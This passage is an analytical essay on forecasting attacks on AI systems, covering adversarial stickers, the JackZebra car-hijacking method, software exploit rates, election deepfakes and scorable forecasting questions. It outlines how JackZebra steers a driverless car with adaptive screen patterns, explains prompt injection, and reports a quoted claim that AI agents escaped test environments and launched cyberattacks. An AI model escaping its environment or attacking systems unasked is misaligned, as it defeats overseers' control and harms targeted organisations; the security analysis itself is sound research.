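Gilmer and colleagues reasoned about attackers without observing them. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had more direct experience, which they reported in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They had tested deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users, with full access to the software. They concluded that much less sophisticated attacks were "currently more probable and just as hard to defend against". Even attackers who knew every component and all the model's parameters seldom succeeded at the first attempt. Patterns shown to a video system worked in some frames and failed in others.

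An attacker also needs more resources when working through a camera. Someone who can send an image file to a system just replaces the image, whereas someone on the street needs a projector or a carefully computed patch. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that designers compare what an attacker stands to gain with the resources an attack requires. Their conclusion is a judgement based on testing rather than a count of attacks, but it agrees with the phishing logs that Apruzzese and colleagues searched, in which criminals used simple methods to blur and crop logos.

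In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, then at Google, asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and judged past work by whether it offered new ideas, targeted a real system and described the attacker realistically. Researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples, and Carlini urged them to attack real systems next because this would expose the limits of their tools. For instance, someone attacking a content filter can submit only a limited number of queries and doesn't know the model or how the system processes images before the model receives them. Malware detectors allow almost no queries.

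Carlini's three suggested targets were content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. All are digital, and each successful attack has an obvious beneficiary. An advertiser who gets an ad past a blocker can do the same on millions of screens. This fits the economic explanation, although Carlini was recommending a research programme, not trying to explain criminals' behaviour.

### Profit from a moving car

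In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to show what a thief could gain by attacking a self-driving car. The attacker steers the car to a chosen place instead of crashing it. They suggest three targets: a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash, and a politically sensitive vehicle.

The JackZebra system uses a second car with a screen on its back, driving about 12 metres in front of the target. Beforehand, the attacker computes patterns that each push the target's steering towards a particular angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. On the road, a rear camera tracks how the target responds, and the software keeps choosing the pattern that will steer the target back to the attacker's route. The screen goes blank at red lights and stop signs so that the target obeys them as usual.

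Sun and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on two driving agents, using 39 routes with one to three junctions. Each agent ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of the routes. The rate fell to 10 out of 13 on routes with three junctions, because the attacker has to misdirect the car at every junction while the car keeps correcting back towards its own route. One agent was TCP, whose GPS rule had defeated the steering patches in earlier simulator tests. A screen that reacts to the car's movements may overcome a correction that a fixed patch cannot, although the two groups' set-ups also differed in other ways.

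The physical test was much more modest. A toy-scale car drove indoors behind another car carrying a phone that displayed the patterns. They turned the rear car's steering left and right when it should have gone straight, but nobody has diverted a commercial vehicle this way.

JackZebra has some economic advantages over a sticker on a sign, because the attacker can choose a valuable victim, reuse the equipment, and take it away afterwards. Vehicles with advertising screens are common enough that one more might not look odd. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few targets. A cash van meets that condition, unlike most taxi passengers.

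The main drawback is that the attacker has to stay directly in front of the victim's cameras for the whole journey, and those cameras may record the lead car and its number plate. A fleet operator that tracks its vehicles could also notice one leaving its route. Even after diverting a van, the thieves still have to open it and escape. If the steering works 87% of the time, as it did in the simulator, and the thieves then have an even chance of opening the van and an even chance of getting away, they would succeed in about 22% of attempts. The two even chances are invented, but any robbery has such steps, and better patterns would not make them easier.

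A gang could instead stop the van by blocking it with a parked car. Driverless vehicles brake for obstacles, so the gang would not need to know anything about the van's software. Hijacking is worth the extra trouble only if arriving quietly at a chosen place matters a great deal, which seems more likely for a kidnapping or an intelligence operation than for an ordinary theft.

### Attackers who do not want money

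Herley points out that attackers without a financial motive often succeed as soon as they gain access. They avoid one of the main obstacles to crime, which is turning that access into cash.

The penalty may hardly matter to a terrorist either, but the success rate and the alternatives are still discouraging. Someone willing to kill people with a car can drive it into them. Deniability, which a fraudster would value, is a disadvantage for a terrorist, because a crash caused by stickers looks like a software fault until somebody claims responsibility and is believed. An optimised attack makes more sense if the aim is to destroy trust in self-driving cars, and the formula does not rule it out. A single proven case of tampering might be enough to show that the machines are unreliable, which an ordinary attack with a vehicle would not do.

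Protesters want people to see what they are doing. A traffic cone is cheap and reusable, works whatever software the car runs, does no permanent damage and looks good in a photograph. A pattern too subtle for bystanders to notice would lose them most of the publicity, even if it stopped the car just as reliably.

Among civilians, people avoiding surveillance have the most reason to use an optimised pattern. The attack requires being in front of cameras, which they have to do anyway. A mask or hat hides a face from most systems but can attract a guard's attention, which a pattern that looked like ordinary clothing would not. The pattern would have to be very reliable, because one recording may be enough to identify the wearer. A shirt that works on 90% of cameras would get its wearer past ten of them undetected only 35% of the time, if the results are independent. The wearer usually cannot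 find out whether a shirt worked, and so cannot learn which ones to trust.

The trade-off is most favourable for an army. Its enemy is already trying to destroy its vehicles, so being caught using a disguise brings little extra penalty, and the army has no need to deny it. Suppose a truck and its load are worth $100,000 and a coat of paint costs $200. The paint is worth the money if it lowers the chance of losing the truck by more than 0.2 percentage points while it lasts. These figures are invented, but they suggest why an army might paint zebra stripes on its trucks without testing them first. An army's use of stripes is therefore poor evidence that they work.

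An army may also capture the enemy's drones and test patterns on their software instead of guessing which will work. It can spread the cost of this research over thousands of vehicles, so a $1 million project that produced a pattern for 5,000 trucks would cost $200 per truck. Of these four kinds of attacker, an army therefore has the most reason to move from crude patterns to optimised ones, provided the pattern works for long enough before the enemy retrains its models.

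### Testing the explanation

The economic explanation is strongest for thieves, because that is the case Florêncio and Herley studied. They assume that attackers want only money and don't know their victims. They exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as the well-resourced groups, often working for states, that pursue one target for months. For an ideologue or a government, the gain, G, is whatever the goal is worth to them, and outsiders can only guess at it.

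Explaining the rarity of attacks by their low gain can be circular, because an economist can conclude that the gain was too small whenever nobody attacks and large enough whenever somebody does. To avoid this, the economist has to say beforehand how large a gain would prompt an attack.

Criminals soon used one attack that Florêncio and Herley had thought they would not need. In 2010 Steven Murdoch and colleagues had demonstrated a way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen chip card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley reasoned that criminals could use American cards instead, since these lacked the protection and European shops accepted them. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015), in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, report that about 40 forged cards using the method turned up in 2011. Each contained two chips, one cut from a genuine stolen card. Finextra's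 *Researchers reveal chip and PIN hack* reports takings of around €600,000 from 7,000 transactions, and five arrests in 2011 and 2012.

The fraud fits the formula in hindsight, since the cards brought in about €15,000 each. But it is a reason not to assume that criminals will always find something easier than an academic attack. They adopted this one within about a year, even though someone had to stand at a till for each transaction, which brought in €86 on average. The attack had two advantages over most adversarial patterns. Many card issuers used the same protocol, so a method that worked in one terminal had a good chance of working in others, and the thief knew at once whether it had worked.

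*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) shows how to test this kind of reasoning. It assumes that a new software attack costs a lot to develop but little to run, so an attacker should keep using an old method until it is no longer profitable. It therefore predicts that criminals who attack on a large scale will mostly exploit one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Records from the security company Symantec, covering two million attack signatures, supported these predictions. Earlier studies cited in the paper had found attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

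Nobody has a comparable collection of physical attacks, but the explanation can still be tested. If it is right, optimised patterns should appear first where crude methods are ineffective or heavily punished, and among people who can use one pattern many times. If police in one state start catching drivers who use plain plate covers, sales of inconspicuous stickers should rise there and not in neighbouring states. If burglars started wearing optimised patterns where an ordinary mask would work just as well, that would be evidence against the explanation.

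It also overlaps with the view that attacks fail on real products, because a low success rate enters the formula as a low p. But if technical failure is the main obstacle, reliable patterns should soon lead to more attacks of every kind, whereas if the main obstacle is that attackers have alternatives, most would keep using covers, cones and masks even after the patterns became reliable.

AI tools could make attacks cheaper and more effective. JackZebra's code is already public and is about 3,400 lines long, and an AI model that can adapt such code to a new target would replace some of the expertise an attacker now needs. In the toll example, making the sticker cheaper didn't make it the better buy, but raising its success rate from 60% to 78% would be enough to do so. An AI tool that helps an attacker test patterns against a real product therefore matters more than one that only computes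 them faster.

The gains could also grow as companies replace guards and cashiers with camera systems that control entry to buildings or calculate what shoppers owe. The person in front of the camera has something to gain from each decision and can try again the next day. Replacing the guard or cashier would also remove the person who, in the cases Gilmer and colleagues considered, would have noticed the machine's mistake.

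## Lessons for forecasting threats from AI

By 2018 a forecaster could be nearly certain that stickers would make a sign classifier fail, because researchers had filmed this. To predict crimes, the forecaster also had to judge how likely the other conditions for an attack were to be met.

### A chain of conditions

Let A mean that the attack is possible, B that it works on deployed systems, C that someone wants the result, and D that no easier route exists. The probability that someone uses the attack is

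P(use) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A, B) · P(D | A, B, C)

where the upright bar means "given that". Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that the attack is possible and puts the other three probabilities at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. These figures are invented. Multiplied together, they give 0.0108, or about a 1% chance of use.

Another laboratory success would raise the estimated chance of the attack being used from 1.1% to at most 1.2%, even if it made the forecaster completely certain that the attack was possible. Learning that every easier route had closed would raise it to 5.4%.

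The formula is correct only if each probability is estimated given that the earlier conditions hold, because the four conditions are not independent. Somebody who badly wants to fool a particular car can buy one and practise on it, which makes success on the real product more likely. The same person may want the attack because the police have shut off the cruder methods. Suppose that when someone wants the result, the attack works on the product half the time and there is no easier route half the time. The chance of use is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or nearly 7%. Each of the last two probabilities could still average 0.2 over all cases if it were about 0.07 when nobody wants the result. A forecaster who multiplied the averages would underestimate the chance of use by a factor of six.

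Even if criminals have only a 1% chance of using any one attack, the chance that they will use at least one of many can be high. If researchers demonstrated 100 attacks, each with an independent 1.1% chance of use, the chance that criminals would use at least one would be about two-thirds. Forecasters who expected trouble from adversarial examples in general were therefore more likely to be right than those who specifically predicted attacks on stop signs.

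### How often attackers use known software flaws

Software security has a real figure to compare with the invented one. Researchers number published flaws in a common list called CVE, and companies use networks of sensors to detect attacks. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cite a study that observed attackers using only 5% of flaws. In December 2024 the US government's own list of exploited flaws had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of the 260,000 flaws published by then. That list is deliberately limited to flaws that have a remedy and that matter to government systems or critical infrastructure.

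More recent counts fall between these figures. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same months and down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Many of the exploited flaws are old, so this ratio is not quite the share of new flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck (2026), the security company where Garrity works, added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, and fewer than half of them had identification numbers from that year.

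Attack code is much more common than attacks. According to CIO Dive, VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for about 10,500 security flaws in 2025, yet attackers used less than 1% of flaws. AI generated a large part of the year's increase in exploits, and much of that code did not work.

AI has also made flaws easier to find, but so far attacks have not risen to match. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws found with the help of AI, of which attackers had used 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for published flaws overall. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws grew by 45%, while the number newly known to be exploited grew by 10%. Garrity concluded that the danger from AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped, but warned that attacks often come months or years after a flaw is published. The data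 end in mid-2026, so they cannot show what effect more capable models will have.

These rates resemble the invented 1% only by coincidence. The true figure for physical attacks is probably lower, because a numbered software flaw is in a product that people use and so already meets the second condition, whereas a sticker that fools a research model does not.

Software security also shows that forecasters who watch only public demonstrations will miss some attacks. According to VulnCheck, about a third of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Criminals had worked out the attack themselves or bought it privately. Official records also lag. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and of the 61 newly exploited flaws it saw in use there in early 2026, only 12 had reached the US government's list. If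 so many attacks are missed in a field with this much monitoring, a lack of reports about altered road signs is even weaker evidence that no attacks are happening.

### Hijacked cars and stolen cars

In a 2015 demonstration, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles, but hijacking moving cars from a distance has not become a common crime.

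Electronic car theft is common outside the laboratory, but remote hijacking of moving cars is not. Thieves use a pair of radio devices to pick up the signal of a key inside a house and relay it to the car on the drive, which then unlocks and starts. This attack is less impressive than hijacking, and it requires somebody to stand outside the victim's home at night. But the thief leaves with a car to sell, whereas a hijacker who cuts a stranger's engine on the motorway gets nothing unless someone pays them to do it.

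### Deepfakes in two elections

AI-made fakes in elections are a closer parallel to adversarial stickers, because experts expected the fakes to do great damage by a particular date. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects warnings made before the 2024 elections. One commentator predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and in one large survey, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

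What followed was much milder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case that WIRED magazine had collected from 2024 elections around the world. Of the 78 cases, 39 had no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a copy of his own voice. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the analysis estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. Most people used these easier methods that didn't need AI. In the US election, misleading material made by ordinary editing was seven times as common as AI-generated content. Gizmodo reported that only 6% of more than 1,000 catalogued falsehoods about that election involved AI.

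The best-known deceptive case shows how little the cost of production can matter. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to PolitiFact, the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and the political consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. In the attacker's calculation, C was almost zero but F was very large, and nobody repeated the trick.

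Simon and Altay add a reason that has nothing to do with AI: changing people's votes is very hard. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on which candidates Americans voted for in general elections. A forecast of harm therefore needs a fifth condition, that the attack achieves what the attacker wanted.

Spending on AI-generated political ads then rose sharply. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, had warned that the quiet of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 cycle. By 4 September 2026 the project had identified at least 164 of them, worth just under $80 million, according to its *Majority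 of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the final figure for the midterms as $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. The project finds ads partly through news reports and AI disclaimers, so closer attention may explain some of the growth, but it can hardly explain a 3,000-fold increase.

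Spending on AI-generated political ads grew, but as far as anyone can tell, their effect did not. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not moved voters. Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90% of them, and the party lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won in Texas. These results are weak evidence, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the ads. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust, which are harder to measure.

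Many warnings about adversarial stickers did not separate predictions about how much a technology would be used from predictions about what effect it would have. The difference matters in forecasts about AI and elections. A prediction in 2024 that campaigns would continue to make little use of AI would have been badly wrong within two years, but a prediction that AI would not decide elections would still look right.

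### Attacks that did spread

Some attacks on AI, and some that use it, have moved quickly from demonstration to use. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an AI model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The Brazilian court petition and the Morse code message, both among the incidents of mid-2026, were prompt injections. Intruders have also used AI to break into organisations. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to carry out most of the steps in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them.

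Attackers also target AI products through ordinary software flaws. Garrity counted 28 flaws in AI products among those newly exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers got into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, by exploiting flaws in its code rather than by fooling a model, then stole login credentials and installed software that mines cryptocurrency.

The table compares these attacks with the ones that stayed rare.

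| Threat | Works from a distance | Cheap to repeat | What the attacker gains | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on road signs | No | Partly, since one sign affects many cars | Disruption, which is hard to sell | Hardly any known |
| Remote hijacking of moving cars | Yes | Yes, until the maker fixes the flaw | Disruption | Hardly any known |
| Relay theft of cars | No | Yes | A car | Common |
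| Flaws in website software | Yes | Yes | Data, access or computing power | Common |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Money, access or a favourable decision | Spreading |
| Deceptive election deepfakes, 2024 | Yes | Yes, apart from the penalties | Votes, if anyone is persuaded | Less than predicted |
| Paint on military trucks | No | Yes | A truck that survives | Recent, in one war |

Attackers clearly benefit when they can work remotely and repeat an attack easily. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws that Garrity counted, and an attacker who can break into one such site can often break into thousands. But the remote attack on the Jeep did not become common, while relay theft did, even though it is local. Whether the attacker can collect a gain separates common attacks from rare ones better than distance does. That rule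 comes from seven cases whose outcomes are already known, so it needs testing on new ones.

One forecast of attacks on AI has held up in part. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 meeting of security specialists, lawyers and officials about such attacks. The participants suspected that attacks would be most common where private hackers could make money or states could gain a strategic advantage. The striped trucks of 2026 fit the part about states. The forecast was loose, with no dates or numbers, but it was based on attackers' motives rather than on what a model could be made to misread.

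### What researchers publish

Some critics hold that security research overstates threats as a matter of course, because a working attack makes a paper and a failed one usually does not. The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let s be the share of tests in which an attack works, a the chance that researchers publish a success, and b the chance that they publish a failure. The share of published tests that report success is

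s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

If attacks work in 20% of tests, and researchers publish 90% of successes but only 10% of failures, 69% of published tests report success. A forecaster who took the literature at face value would put 0.69 instead of 0.2 into the chain and estimate a 3.7% chance of use, more than three times too high. The four-car study found a gap of this kind, but attacks also transfer less well to real products, which can explain much of the gap without publication bias.

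Even a forecast that corrects for failed experiments doesn't measure attackers' motives or the alternatives available to them. Musser and colleagues observed that research on attacking AI concentrates on a few types, such as adversarial examples, "that may not represent plausible real-world attack scenarios". Much of it, for instance, assumes an attacker who can edit individual pixels. Simon and Altay list reasons beyond laboratory research why alarm about AI and elections exceeded the evidence, including self-serving claims by companies and academics, competition for attention, political opportunism, and genuine concern. Scholars can also have an incentive to understate a threat, since those who have publicly called it exaggerated have a reputation to protect.

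### What quiet years can and cannot prove

Others reply that the quiet years prove little, first because attackers had few targets. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that an attack will become common once targets are plentiful and a 50% chance that it never will. While targets are scarce, a quiet year is very likely either way. If its probability is 90% in the first case and 100% in the second, a quiet year lowers the forecaster's estimate that the attack will become common only from 50% to 47%. If targets had been plentiful, and the probability of a quiet year in the first case only 10%, the estimate would have fallen to 9%. Both calculations assume that people would notice the attacks.

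How informative the absence of known attacks is depends on how many of the target systems have been in use, and for how long. Millions of cars with sign readers and lane-keeping have been on the road for years, so the lack of known attacks on them is informative, at least for attacks that cause repeated crashes. Driverless taxis are newer and there are fewer of them, so the lack of known attacks on them is weaker evidence. Drones that pick out trucks on their own were even rarer until recently, so the lack of known attacks on them in 2020 was not informative.

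A second argument is that warnings prevent the attacks they predict. This certainly happens. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, showed that adversarial examples could get malicious files past Gmail's filters, and worked with Google's engineers to deploy a defence. If nobody ever uses that attack, the forecast will look like a false alarm even though it led to a defence. The Jeep recall is similar. But the argument requires evidence that somebody acted on the warning, and there is little for road signs. The protection found in tests of cars came mostly from features that engineers had built for everyday driving, and the specialised defences often failed.

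The third argument, that use can start abruptly, has become much stronger in 2026. Zebra stripes appeared on Russian trucks within months of the Hornet drone's arrival. Political advertisers' AI spending rose from almost nothing to $187 million in one election cycle. Neither change was triggered by a breakthrough in the attack itself. The Russians used paint, and they started because software was now being used to target their trucks.

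Both camps are right, but about different forecasts. For the probability that a particular attack will be used in the next year or two, the software figures support a starting estimate of a few per cent at most, however impressive the video demonstrating it. Over the longer run, a decade without attacks is weak evidence of what will happen once conditions change. Forecasters can learn more by watching for such changes, for example a police crackdown on plain plate covers or a new weapon that depends on a camera, than by counting the years since the first demonstration.

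### When one event is enough

A 1% chance that someone will put stickers on a sign and cause a crash is tolerable partly because the damage is limited and engineers can learn from the first case. The same chance is very high for a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, such as an engineered pandemic. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such event in 30 years is 26%. There may also be no smaller events from which to estimate the rate.

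The condition about easier routes also means something different in a forecast of deaths. The existence of an easier route helps explain why nobody uses stickers, but a terrorist who drives a car into a crowd instead still kills people. The forecast has to add up all the routes, and an easier one raises the total. Where no easy route exists today, a new AI capability might become the easiest. The last factor in the chain would then be close to 1, and the invented figures would give 5.4% instead of 1.1%.

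Very few people want to cause a catastrophe, but one may be enough, so the number of people able to cause one matters a great deal. Suppose each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. With 1,000 capable people, the chance that at least one tries is 0.1%. If AI tools reduced the need for expertise, which now keeps that number small, and extended the ability to a million people, the chance would be 63%. Evidence about what AI enables novices to do is therefore very important for these risks, though it mattered little for stop signs, which anyone could already knock over.

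Part of this lesson also applies to biological threats. A model that answers difficult questions about a pathogen has demonstrated one step of an attack, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make them work and avoid discovery. Forecasters should estimate the probability of each step separately, as with stickers on road signs. How to respond to a low probability depends on the potential harm. A carmaker may reasonably ignore a 1% risk of doctored signs, but a government should spend heavily to reduce a 1% risk of a pandemic.

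### When nobody is attacking

Some feared harms come from AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. The economic explanation for the rarity of sticker attacks is no reason to expect these harms to be rare, because they don't depend on a criminal deciding whether the profit is worth the risk of a fine. A forecaster needs to assess instead whether a system is capable of the harmful behaviour, whether it behaves that way in ordinary use, whether safeguards fail to stop it, and whether serious damage follows.

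Laboratory findings apply more directly to products in one respect, because researchers often test the same model that customers use and don't have to rely on an attack transferring from one model to another. Scale matters more, because a system can repeat its mistakes without anyone deciding that it should. If a model took a harmful action once in ten million tasks and carried out a billion tasks a month, it would take 100 such actions a month, and no deterrent would reduce that number. The main weakness of these tests is a lack of realism, since researchers may build a situation specifically to draw out the harmful behaviour. They also have the same reason as anyone else to publish striking results.

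Evidence has begun to come from outside the laboratory. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a passing remark by the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa that in the summer of 2026 large groups of AI agents had broken out of their test environments and launched advanced cyberattacks. Such an escape is stronger evidence than a staged demonstration because it shows that the behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it and that at least one safeguard has failed. A forecaster would next need to know how often such escapes happen and how much damage they do.

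### Questions that can be scored

No later event could disprove the forecast by Brundage and colleagues that attacks on AI systems would become more typical, because it did not specify how many attacks or by when. A usable forecast gives a probability for an event that two strangers would agree had or had not happened. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who in 2018 had given a 90% chance of a confirmed sticker-caused crash within five years would have scored 0.81, and someone who had given 1% would have scored 0.0001. A single question cannot distinguish skill from luck, and the score barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, a difference that matters enormously for catastrophes. For those it is better to score forecasts of the steps along the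 way.

The questions below depend on public findings because unreported attacks cannot be scored. Separate questions cover whether attacks work, whether people use them, and what harm results.

1. Before 1 January 2029, will a court, police force or road-safety regulator in any country publicly find that someone deliberately altered a sign, road marking or other object to mislead a vehicle's vision system, and that this injured a person? Research tests do not count, and neither do objects that simply block the road.
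2. Before 1 January 2028, will researchers who test hiding attacks on at least five car models from 2026 or later report an overall success rate above 25%? If nobody publishes such a test, the question is void.
3. Before 1 January 2028, will a government, or a laboratory that has examined a captured vehicle, report that an army used camouflage in combat that somebody had computed with the help of a vision model?
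4. In the second half of 2027, will the number of flaws newly known to be exploited exceed 2% of the number newly published, by VulnCheck's count?
5. Will the Wesleyan Media Project find more than $500 million of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2028 US elections?
6. Before 1 January 2029, will a randomised experiment with at least 100,000 voters find that AI-generated ads shifted the vote by at least one percentage point more than ads made without AI?
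7. Before 1 January 2028, will an AI developer or a government agency confirm that an AI agent broke into an outside organisation's computers without any person having told it to, and that the organisation lost at least $1 million as a result?
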